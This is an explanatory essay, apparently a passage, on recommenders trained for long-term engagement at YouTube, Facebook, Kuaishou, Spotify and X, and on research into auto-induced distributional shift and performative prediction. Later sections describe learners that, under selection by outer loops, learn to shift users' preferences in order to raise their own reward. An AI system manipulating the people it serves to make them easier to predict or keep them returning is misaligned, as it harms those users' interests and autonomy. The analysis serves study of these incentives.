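### What the live tests measured

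YouTube tested these components one after another on live traffic. Each improvement became part of the system that supplied data for the next test, so the results don't add up to a single total.

| Change | Watch time | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | no figure given |
| Importance weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |

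To test exploration, the engineers first sampled recommendations when serving them, without changing the training, and found no significant difference in watch time. They then divided users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and gave exploratory recommendations to only one of the small groups. They trained one model on data from the large group and the small group without exploration, and a second on data from the large group and the exploratory group. The second model increased watch time by 0.07 per cent. Both models had the same amount of data, so the gain came from the exploratory recommendations in the second model's training data.

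The importance weights changed the recommendations more than they changed viewing. The share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos nearly tripled. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53 per cent, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. That interpretation is generous, since total watch time didn't change significantly and people may have been abandoning videos sooner. In the next test, watch time rose and the number of videos viewed fell, and they counted that as an improvement too.

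Another five-day test supports the explanation for the top-K gain. Compared with K = 16, setting K to 1, which switches the multiplier off, reduced watch time by 0.66 per cent, and setting it to 2 reduced watch time by 0.35 per cent. K = 32 performed about as well as K = 16.

The control and test models used the same reward in every experiment, summed over the same hours, so none of these figures measures the effect of a longer horizon. The 0.85 per cent gain came from training for a page of videos instead of a single slot, and a myopic recommender might have gained from a similar change.

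The tests were also poorly suited to detecting any strategy that builds up over several rounds. They lasted days, and only a small portion of users saw the test model. In the usual set-up, nearly all the logged feedback therefore came from users served by the control model, so the test model had little chance to learn from its own effects on users.

Chen's generator was also limited because it was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model scored its nominations. The production ranker that Ie and colleagues used as their baseline scored videos by immediate expected engagement, along with other objectives. If the same kind of ranker scored the nominations from Chen's generator, a video nominated because hours of viewing tended to follow it was still ranked largely on the immediate response it was expected to get.

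### SlateQ's account of long-term value

Ie and colleagues put long-term value into the ranker itself. They had to estimate the value of a whole slate, and there are too many slates to learn about one by one. Even three videos out of a thousand candidates make about 166 million combinations. SlateQ gets round this with two assumptions:

- **Single choice.** The viewer picks one item from the slate or none. If she comes back for another, that counts as a new choice in a new state.
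- **Dependence on the selected item.** The reward and her next state depend only on what she picked, and the rest of the slate has no effect on them.

The second assumption leaves out the influence of items a user sees but doesn't open. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that such items may still arouse her curiosity, but they treat the assumption as a reasonable simplification. A page of alarming thumbnails might also leave someone more anxious even if she opens none of them, and SlateQ would assign no value, good or bad, to that change.

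Given both assumptions, the value of a slate is an average over its items:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that a viewer in state s picks item i from slate A, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if she does. The system now needs one long-term value per video, plus click predictions, which YouTube's ranker already made.

In a simulation with 20 topics and slates of three, a learner that treated each slate as a separate action had 1,140 slates to learn about. It averaged a return of 164.2 per session, while a version using the decomposition averaged 170.7 after about a sixth of the training time.

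A small example from the paper shows how the best slate can differ from a list of the most attractive items. The system must show two of these three items, and the viewer can choose neither.

| Option | Appeal | Long-term value if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.8 |
| b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | 1 | 1 |

The viewer picks each option in proportion to its appeal. If the slate holds a and b₁, she picks a half the time, b₁ a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. If it holds b₁ and b₂, she picks each a third of the time, and the slate is worth about 0.67. The better slate leaves out a, the item she would be most likely to click, because a draws clicks away from more valuable items.

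Whether this serves her depends on what the values represent. If item a is clickbait that she would regret opening, withholding it helps her. If the b items score higher because they keep her on the site longer tomorrow, the system is giving up what she would pick today for later engagement. Ie and colleagues compare the calculation to a retailer choosing the most profitable range to stock, given that customers buy what appeals to them. They add that engagement, unlike profit, reflects "some form of user satisfaction", though the equations don't depend on that being true.

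Finding the exact best slate takes time, so a live system may use a shortcut that multiplies each item's appeal by its value and picks the items with the highest results. In this example, item a scores 1.6 and each b item scores 1, so the shortcut includes a and misses the best slate. YouTube's live test used this shortcut.

### The live test against a myopic ranker

The test ran for three weeks on the YouTube homepage with a small fraction of users. The control was the production ranker. In the test ranker, the engineers replaced the estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement, but kept the other predictions that went into each video's score. Both rankers used the same neural network design and the same information about users and videos, and were otherwise as similar as the engineers could make them.

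The new ranker counted engagement over a number of days that the paper gives only as N. Because people visit at irregular intervals, it discounted by elapsed time instead of by visit. If a second visit comes t₂ − t₁ after the first, its engagement counts for

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

of its full amount, where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, to take illustrative values, a visit three days later would count for 73 per cent.

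To train the model, the engineers paired each homepage visit with the same user's next one. The target for a clicked video was the engagement it received plus the expected value of the next slate. They calculated that value from predicted clicks and from the long-term values in a slightly older copy of the network, which kept the targets from shifting at every step. Because the existing system had chosen the next slate, the model learned what a video was worth if that system kept choosing the slates afterwards. Chen's generator has the same limitation. Repeated rounds of training and serving can improve on it, because each new model learns from its predecessor's choices.

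Sessions with the long-term ranker had more engagement time than sessions in the control group, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The paper's text gives no overall figure, but in the shorter conference version Ie and colleagues plot the daily gains on a scale marked from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. These gains are small in relative terms, but the control was a highly optimized system serving around a billion users.

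This is better evidence about the horizon than anything in Chen's paper, because counting later engagement changed what the ranker showed, and the change raised engagement. The ranker may have avoided videos that left people dissatisfied, learned more about their interests, or led them towards interests that kept them watching. Any of these could explain the increase, since Ie and colleagues measured engagement but not what users wanted before and after. They also don't report that YouTube adopted SlateQ after the test.

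### The dispute of 2019

The REINFORCE system came to wide public attention in June 2019 through "The Making of a YouTube Radical", a front-page New York Times article by Kevin Roose. The article followed Caleb Cain, a college dropout who looked for guidance on YouTube and fell into far-right conspiracy theories before other YouTube videos helped him get out.

Roose kept hearing from extremists that YouTube had drawn them in, and he found the company's executives "cagey" about the subject. WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019) recounts that his breakthrough was a video of a technical talk by a Google Brain researcher, which had fewer than a thousand views. He asked experts to explain it in plain language. Chen and colleagues had published the equations at a conference in Melbourne that February.

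At an AI conference the same month, that paper's first author, Minmin Chen, made the remark that caused the trouble. "We can really lead the users towards a different state," Chen said, contrasting this with recommending familiar content. The Times set the remark beside Cain's story, described Cain as sucked into a "vortex" of far-right politics, and called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". The American Conservative's *Down, Down, Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole* called the word "vortex" evocative. The New Statesman thought that even without Cain's story, a media corporation's boast about putting its viewers into a different state had a "dystopic ring". YouTube replied that the purpose was to correct the system's bias towards popular videos.

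In Chen's system, "state" is a technical term for the list of numbers that summarizes a viewer's history, and every video the viewer watches changes it. A recommender that gets a cookery fan to try one chess video has led her to a different state, even if she never watches chess again. The remark also describes moving people away from what is familiar, which doesn't fit well with the idea that viewers get drawn further and further into one subject.

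The worry still applies under the technical meaning. Chen and colleagues intend the state to capture users' "evolving" interests, and the training gives a video credit for rewarded activity that follows a change in those interests. If the chess video makes the cookery fan want more chess, that is an induced preference shift, a change in what users want caused by the recommender's choices. The term covers both broadening and narrowing someone's taste. The mathematics allows for such a shift, but the published experiments never looked for one.

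The phrase "long-term addiction machine" overstates what the paper describes. A system that counts rewards for 4 to 10 hours is rewarded for prolonging an evening's viewing, but not for creating a dependence that takes months to develop. We also can't learn from the paper whether the system had any part in a history like Cain's, because that would require audits and experiments with real users.

YouTube's reply is accurate about the importance weights. They are meant to stop the system from favouring videos merely because earlier systems did, and in the live test they moved nominations towards less-exposed videos. But an engineer could add the same weights to a recommender that counted only the next click, so popularity bias doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues also summed the reward over several hours. They write in the introduction that they wanted to maximize each user's "long term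 satisfaction", which they measured by clicks and watch time.

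## How many platforms train for long-term engagement?

Besides YouTube, at least three large services have deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning and published how they work. Facebook used one to decide which notifications to send, Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video app) used one to adjust the ranking of its feed, and Spotify used one to recommend podcasts. Each recommender controls only part of what users see. It is still more common to predict users' immediate responses with a model and add up the predictions with a formula. A company can build a long-term aim into that formula without reinforcement learning, so more services may be pursuing return visits than the number of reinforcement learning systems suggests.

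### Three systems in production

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's system. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's, and *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes Spotify's.

| | Facebook notifications | Kuaishou feed | Spotify podcasts |
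|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Send or drop a notification | Set eight weights in the ranking formula | Pick a show for a banner, or order a shelf of shows |
| Reward | Interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for sending | A short gap before the next visit, plus watch time and interactions | Each day on which the listener plays the recommended show |
| Horizon | "Long term", with no number of days | All later visits, each gap counting 5% less than the one before | 60 days |
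| Live result | "Significant" gains in activity, without figures | App opens up 0.45%, daily users up 0.2% | Podcast listening up 1.7% in the eighth week |
| Share controlled | Certain types of notification | The weights, but not the predictions they multiply | One banner or one shelf in each test |

Facebook previously used supervised models to predict whether a person would click a notification and whether it would lead to meaningful interactions. It used a weighted sum of these predictions to decide what to send, but this missed effects that appeared long afterwards. The replacement estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it only if the first value exceeds the second by enough. If someone would have opened Facebook anyway, both values are high and the notification adds little.

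Facebook also retrained the model every day on data from the people it served, so the model had more opportunity than YouTube's test models to find strategies that build up over several rounds. It performed as well as the old system at first and better over the following days. Gauci and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the improvement, extrapolation error. A network that learns from another system's logs has to estimate the value of choices that system rarely or never made, and some of its estimates are unrealistic. Once the new policy makes those choices itself, the results correct the estimates.

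A second Facebook model handled notifications to people who run pages, and learned from several weeks of data. Earlier supervised models had made these administrators more active but had lowered click rates. The new model improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering them.

Kuaishou wanted to raise retention, meaning the share of users who come back, usually measured the next day. A return visit is hard to credit to one video, because a session contains many videos and the return comes hours or days later. Cai and colleagues therefore left the choice of videos to a formula and trained a policy to adjust it. Eight models predict the viewer's responses to each candidate video, such as watching to the end, liking, commenting or following. At each request, the policy picks a weight from 0 to 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.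 The policy can favour videos a viewer is likely to comment on over videos she is likely to finish, but it can't single out a particular video.

The system doesn't discount anything within a session. Between sessions the discount factor is 0.95, so the gap between visits fourteen visits later still counts about half as much as the next one. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of counting later gaps in a simulator built from a public dataset of short-video logs. With a basic version that tried to shorten only the next gap, users returned after 2.001 days on average. A discount factor of 0.9 across sessions lowered the average to 1.961 days, and the rest of their techniques together lowered it by more, to 1.892 days.

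The live test compared the policy with a standard automated search for good ranking weights, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon either. The gains in retention and daily users grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply over the next 20, and then settled. Next-day retention ended up 0.053 per cent higher. Cai and colleagues say that even 0.01 per cent is statistically significant on short-video platforms. They treat retention as reflecting user satisfaction and report no separate measure of satisfaction from the live test.

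Spotify's method is simpler than the other two. For shows a listener has never tried, it ranks candidates by

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

The second factor is 1, for the first day, plus the number of later days within a 60-day window on which the listener is expected to return to the show. A show with a 10 per cent chance of a listen and one expected return day scores 0.2. A show with a 6 per cent chance and five expected return days scores 0.36, so it ranks higher. An ordinary regression on past listening estimates the number of return days. Maystre and colleagues interpret the method as a single round of policy improvement, which assumes that the rest of the app keeps recommending as before.

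In a first test, each user in twelve markets saw a banner recommending one of the shows that editors had picked from Spotify's own and exclusive titles. The long-term policy brought fewer first listens than the control, which chose the show most likely to get one. But over 60 days, people spent 81 per cent more minutes with the recommended show. That figure covers only the 63 per cent of users for whom the competing policies didn't all pick the same show, and it excludes their other listening. A later test reordered a whole shelf for nine weeks, and podcast listening across the app rose by 1.7 per cent.

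This score rewards habits only with a single show. If a chess podcast gains a regular listener, the recommender gets credit for her listening to that podcast, but not to the other chess shows she takes up because it gave her a taste for chess. The mathematical model also assumes that recommendations don't affect whether people leave Spotify. A policy trained on this score therefore gets less reward for changing a listener's general tastes than one trained on total listening time.

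### Weighted sums with a long-term aim

Facebook replaced a weighted sum of predictions, and Kuaishou's policy adjusts one. X ranks its For You feed with the same kind of formula, and on 13 August 2026 it published the actual weights. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report whose title says that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like, the base weights include:

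| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. X's developers added a note the next day to explain this, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a viewer is over a thousand times more likely to like a post than to report it. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, while a 0.01 per cent chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

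A platform can build a long-term aim into its weights. Suppose X's analysts found that a like leads on average to 0.05 extra visits over the next month, and a reply to 0.5. (Antipov reports no such finding, and these figures are invented to match the ten-to-one ratio of X's weights.) Two posts would then compare as follows.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with X's weights | Expected extra visits |
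|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 12% | 1% | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 | 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 | 0.002 + 0.015 = 0.017 |

Post A is more likely to get a response and would rank first if likes and replies counted equally, but X's weights put post B first. Each score is ten times the expected number of extra visits, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by expected future visits. This ranking requires no planning by the model, because analysts worked out what tends to follow a reply and the formula applies their answer to every post.

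The expected return days in Spotify's score serve the same purpose as these weights, but Spotify estimates them separately for each listener and show. A fixed weight is the same for every reply, including an angry one from a user who then stays off the app for a week.

Such weights can also be wrong if the analysts mistake correlation for cause. People who reply a lot may be people who would visit every day anyway. A high weight on replies would then fill the feed with posts that provoke replies without bringing anyone back. Analysts can check this by raising the weight for a random group of users, if the experiment runs long enough.

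A quick measurement that stands in for a slow one is called a proxy, or surrogate. Drug trials often measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take too long. Maystre and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in 2022 on five such proxies at a large video streaming service:

- the diversity of what people watch
- repeated consumption
- high-quality consumption
- topics that persist over time
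- revisits to particular pages

Training the recommender on these proxies as well as immediate engagement improved some longer-term outcomes. Spotify has also studied proxies for podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) uses a listener's early response to estimate long-term engagement, so that a bandit algorithm doesn't have to wait for the full result. Its tests used records of past listening.

Companies also revise their weights. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* relayed an interpretation of the 2023 formula in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. In the August 2026 release, a reply was worth five reposts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing the code. The August weights may also be out of date,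 since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October 2026 that Musk had announced two more changes, which would make the feed less dependent on likes, reposts and replies. A company can also test how new weights affect retention, as the music service Willow did with its changes.

### Why these policies are hard to evaluate

A company can test whether a new policy brings people back next month by running it for a month or by estimating the result from existing logs. Facebook's platform makes such estimates automatically during training. One method trains a model to predict rewards and applies it to the choices the new policy would have made, but this fails if the predictions are biased. Another uses importance weights, as YouTube's training does, and its results can be very noisy. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two and have low bias if either part is accurate.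 On one Facebook dataset, the estimated reward of a new policy was roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the old system, but Gauci and colleagues don't report a result from live use for comparison.

The effect of a single recommendation on months of listening is tiny. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifelong health. Even large A/B tests of substantial, lasting changes often produce results indistinguishable from ordinary variation in people's behavior. It is also unclear which recommendation to credit. A listener may discover a show through a banner but keep listening because she later sees it on the home page, and different teams run the banner and the home page.

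Spotify dealt with the noise by assuming that a recommendation's benefit comes through the listener forming a habit with the recommended show. In offline experiments, this cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more generic methods. The assumption leaves out indirect effects, such as a bad recommendation annoying someone into closing the app, though Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that such effects probably exist. Total podcast listening rose in the shelf test, which partly answers the worry that listening to recommended shows merely replaced other podcast listening.

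The same papers mention some failures. Kuaishou left TD3, a leading reinforcement learning method, out of its live test because training was unstable. Penalizing the policy for departing from logged behavior, a common remedy, either failed to stabilize training or made learning less efficient. At Facebook, Gauci and colleagues warn that a model trained on a badly formulated problem can make live results worse. They built a tool to screen problem formulations in advance, and report that it caught many faulty ones. These papers are about successful systems and mention failures only in passing, so the published record probably omits projects that companies abandoned.

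Among other things, the tool checks whether the system's choices help predict the user's next state. If they don't, engineers should reconsider the choices they have given the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score if nothing in the present state helps predict the next one. Reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage only where today's recommendation affects the user's later state.

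### How much of the industry is visible?

Maystre and colleagues write that companies "almost invariably" train recommenders on short-term metrics. This claim makes their own system stand out, so they have some interest in making it, but they also have inside knowledge of the industry. The research literature can make long-term training look more common than they say. A 2021 survey they cite covers more than a hundred papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation, far more than the number of documented deployments. The 2026 economics survey still treats Horizon, published in 2018, as the clearest public account of the infrastructure a reinforcement learning recommender needs.

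We also learn little about a system's horizon from the label "reinforcement learning". Maystre and colleagues mention a system for news articles with a discount factor of 0.4 per recommendation and one for product feeds with 0.9. A click ten recommendations later counts for about 0.01 per cent of its value in the first system and 35 per cent in the second, and both horizons are much shorter than Spotify's 60 days.

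This evidence shows a shift to reinforcement learning in a few well-documented systems, not across the industry. YouTube followed REINFORCE with another reinforcement learning method for candidate generation, which Maystre and colleagues call a successful implementation, and Kuaishou has since used reinforcement learning in OneRec, its generative recommender. But the public evidence consists largely of what companies chose to publish. YouTube hasn't disclosed its exact reward, and Facebook didn't disclose the weights in its reward or the size of its gains.

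X has disclosed more about its recommender than most platforms. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring model before the August release. Antipov says the public version comes with synthetic data for experiments. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X held back the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. If another company were training its main feed to maximize visits over six months without publishing anything about it, outsiders would have no comparable code to inspect.

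## Can a recommender rewarded only for immediate clicks still learn to change its users?

Most recommenders still predict immediate responses, and their training gives them no credit for what a viewer does next week. But repeatedly showing items, logging the responses and retraining on them can shift people's interests even when nothing rewards the shift. If a company also chooses among trained models by their later results, it may keep the ones that change people in profitable ways.

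### Causing a shift and exploiting it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. On a news site, the shift can affect who visits, as when inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away. It can also affect what the same readers click, as when a false story seems more plausible to someone who has seen it before. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid crashing.

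A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and the accuracy figure is the same either way. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to change users is *present* if changing them would raise performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour at better than chance rates, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

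If some readers are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. This incentive stays hidden from a myopic model whose training never connects today's articles with tomorrow's audience. Even if a change in training reveals it, the model may not act on it, perhaps because it can't predict which articles would make those readers leave.

### Narrowing that nobody rewards

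*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interest in each item changes as she responds to it. The chance that she clicks an item is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), so an interest of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 2 gives 88 per cent. Each item has a step size between −0.01 and 0.01. If the step is positive, clicking the item raises her interest by that amount and ignoring it lowers her interest equally.

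With a step of 0.01, a user's interest in an item rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average when it is at 1, and by 0.0076 when it is at 2. Interest therefore grows faster the higher it is, and mild dislike deepens in the same way. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started.

The simulated site showed five items at a time, and the team compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps, averaging 30 runs. From fastest to slowest degeneration, they were:

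| Recommender | How it chose the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knew the step sizes and showed the items with the largest |
| Oracle | Knew her present interests exactly and showed the highest |
| Thompson sampling | A bandit that samples from its uncertainty about each item |
| Upper Confidence Bound | A bandit that adds a bonus to items with little data |
| Random | Picked at random |

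The optimal oracle is the far-sighted recommender of the group because it also maximizes clicks over the long run, while the plain oracle is a perfect myopic recommender. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most. Aiming at future clicks explains only the difference in how fast the two oracles caused this narrowing.

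Exploration isn't a reliable remedy, because it can help a system discover the most self-reinforcing items sooner. Random recommendations also led to degeneration, though slowly. If the catalogue is fixed and a site keeps recommending forever, it has to show at least one item infinitely often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the catalogue has to grow at least in proportion to time for a site to cap how often it shows each item.

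All this follows from an assumption about the user. Someone who gets bored after her hundredth chess video wouldn't behave like the simulated user. But the model still shows why narrowing on a real site is poor evidence that the recommender was trained for long-term engagement.

### The stable model and the best one

Retraining can also settle on a model without finding the one that gains most from changing people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, when a bank estimates that a borrower is risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest error when each candidate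 is judged on the data it would produce.

The biased-coin example also applies to a video site. Suppose half the viewers would click a chess video 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. Suppose also that for every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the actual click rate moves 2 points in the same direction, perhaps because the site shows more chess videos to people predicted to click them.

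A model trained before it has any influence predicts 70 per cent for the chess-leaning group. Once the site uses it, the real rate is 74 per cent. Retraining raises the prediction to 74, the rate rises to 74.8, and the process converges on 75. Perdomo and colleagues' formulas give these results (the other group is the mirror image):

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate in use | Mean squared error |
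|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any influence | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates how often chess-leaning viewers will click. This changes the viewers, pushing both groups' click rates further from 50 per cent. The model's error is lower as a result, because people who nearly always or nearly never click are easier to predict.

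Retraining doesn't lead to this model. On data from viewers already using the stable model, the exaggerating model has an error of 0.1944, which is higher than the stable model's. Its error is lower only after its use has changed people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls the two ways of lowering error "learning" and "steering". Compared with the stable model, the exaggerating model's error is about 0.007 higher from learning and about 0.011 lower from steering.

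So repeated retraining moves the chess-leaning viewers from 70 to 75 per cent without exploiting the shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped and people respond only mildly to changes in the model. If those conditions fail, it may never settle. Even a stable point can be a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error of all, once the model's effects on people are taken into account.

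Accurate predictions don't show that a recommender has left its users unchanged, either. The stable model in the table, for example, makes exactly correct predictions about people it has changed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes and still match them so closely that no efficient computation can distinguish the predictions from the outcomes.

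Finding the exaggerating model requires deploying several models and comparing their results after each has influenced its own users. Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when an automatic procedure does this.

### A game against one's own last move

They designed two tests, each so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit its influence on future data if its training revealed the incentive to do so. In the first, a model repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the first number's variance in the next round. A model fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to make the next round easier to predict.

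The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma. At each step a program chooses to "cooperate" or "defect", and its reward depends on what it chose the time before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by ½ and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A program that always defects averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return for any discount factor above 0.5, but the programs were trained with REINFORCE at a discount factor of 0, so they were supposed to defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means giving up immediate reward to reach a state with higher rewards, much as showing video B did in the earlier example.

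The ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At set intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This is an outer loop, a process that selects among learners by their results. With large populations (the team tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though each was still trained only on immediate reward and the reward itself had not changed.

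Failures occurred even when the interval was a single step and the outer loop used only the latest reward. For example, if five learners all cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another. At the next step the original defector defects again and earns −½, and one step later the copy does too. Both now earn less than the cooperators, so the outer loop starts replacing them. A learner's last move usually resembles its present one, so selecting on the latest reward also favors learners whose previous move raised that reward.

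A longer time horizon can also reveal the incentive. With an outer loop that summed rewards over the whole interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

They also reported failures without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 estimates the average immediate reward of each action. A program that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, which can make the two actions look equally good. In 10 of 30 runs, the program ended up cooperating most of the time, but the team had to give it a false memory of a bad defection and start it in the cooperative state. Without such a start it always learned to defect, so this result is much weaker than the one for population-based training. A later post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*,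 attributes the result to Q-learning "of a particular form".

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. A successful replication would confirm how these algorithms behave in the game, but it couldn't show that real users offer a similar incentive.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the system puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic always rises slightly. Readers were therefore certain to change somewhat, and the experiment measured whether an outer loop would add to that change.

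The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the click. The team trained 20 networks at a time, with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. They ran 20 trials with matching random seeds.

With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Audiences typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. An accurate recommender might change people more in any case, so the team compared how much readers changed at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less change at low accuracy. The team took this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit these changes.

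A more uniform audience is easier to predict, which weakens that comparison because accuracy is partly a result of the change. The findings also depended on a fairly even mix of readers at the start and an audience that changed faster than individual interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their results show that selecting for accuracy alone can increase the change in users, but not how large the effect would be on an actual news site.

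The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among the copies of the environment. A learner that acts to increase later rewards from one set of users moves on before it can receive them, and another learner receives them instead. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners, though with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

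Swapping failed on the news site. It had no significant effect on how much readers changed under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. The copies had developed different audiences, so a network that suited one audience could be wrong for the next. A real service could imitate swapping by assigning each user to a different version every day, but then it couldn't tell which version had brought a user back a month later.

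### A/B tests as an outer loop

Companies also run an outer loop when they test different versions of a recommender on random groups of users and keep the one with the best results. The music service Willow tested its changes this way.

In the earlier example of two videos, B narrows the viewer's taste. Suppose a company tests a version that starts with A against one that happens to start with B. The version starting with A wins if the test lasts one step, but the one starting with B wins if it lasts three. The length of the test therefore acts as the horizon, even if both versions use only myopic models. Staff may keep the version starting with B without knowing that it won by changing viewers' taste.

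But the company must first have a version that starts with B, and myopic training would produce one only through an error, an odd weighting or some unrelated design choice. Population-based training had up to a thousand learners to choose from and could select again every few steps. Choosing the better of two versions gives at most one bit of information about what works, so ten such tests give at most ten bits, which is very little for finding a strategy as specific as narrowing certain viewers' tastes in a certain order. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to pursue long-term results, treats engineers' tuning of training set-ups as a weak outer loop of this kind and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter.

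A company also carries over less from one round to the next than population-based training does, which copies everything a successful learner has learned. Companies more often use A/B tests to decide whether to keep a design change, such as a new input or a different weight on replies, and then retrain the model on fresh data. A tendency to change users lasts only if the new design tends to produce it again. Automated searches for ranking weights, like the one Kuaishou used as its baseline, can try more candidates, but they also adjust settings without changing the trained predictors.

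Many tests are also too short or too noisy to select for changes in users' tastes. A test of a few days, like YouTube's for REINFORCE, would miss a taste that takes months to develop, though Kuaishou's test ran long enough to select for slower changes. If noise determines which version wins, which Spotify's researchers describe as a common risk, the outer loop doesn't favor any particular behavior.

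Human judgement can weaken or strengthen the selection for retention. Managers can reject a version that raises retention with clickbait, which population-based training would never do. But they can object only to effects they notice, and a dashboard of return visits doesn't show why people returned. Staff who want higher retention may also strengthen the selection by proposing versions they expect to raise it, instead of waiting for a random variation that does.

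Even a strong outer loop might not produce a model that plans. A reader of *Non-myopia stories* objected that selection favours behaviours similar to those that succeeded before, which needn't involve weighing the expected results of each action. The version that starts with B is an example, since its models contain no estimate of later viewing and the only long-term comparison came from the company's test. A company could look for this effect by checking its records to see whether users' interests changed more under the versions it kept than under those it dropped.

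## What do simulations show about recommenders that shift preferences?

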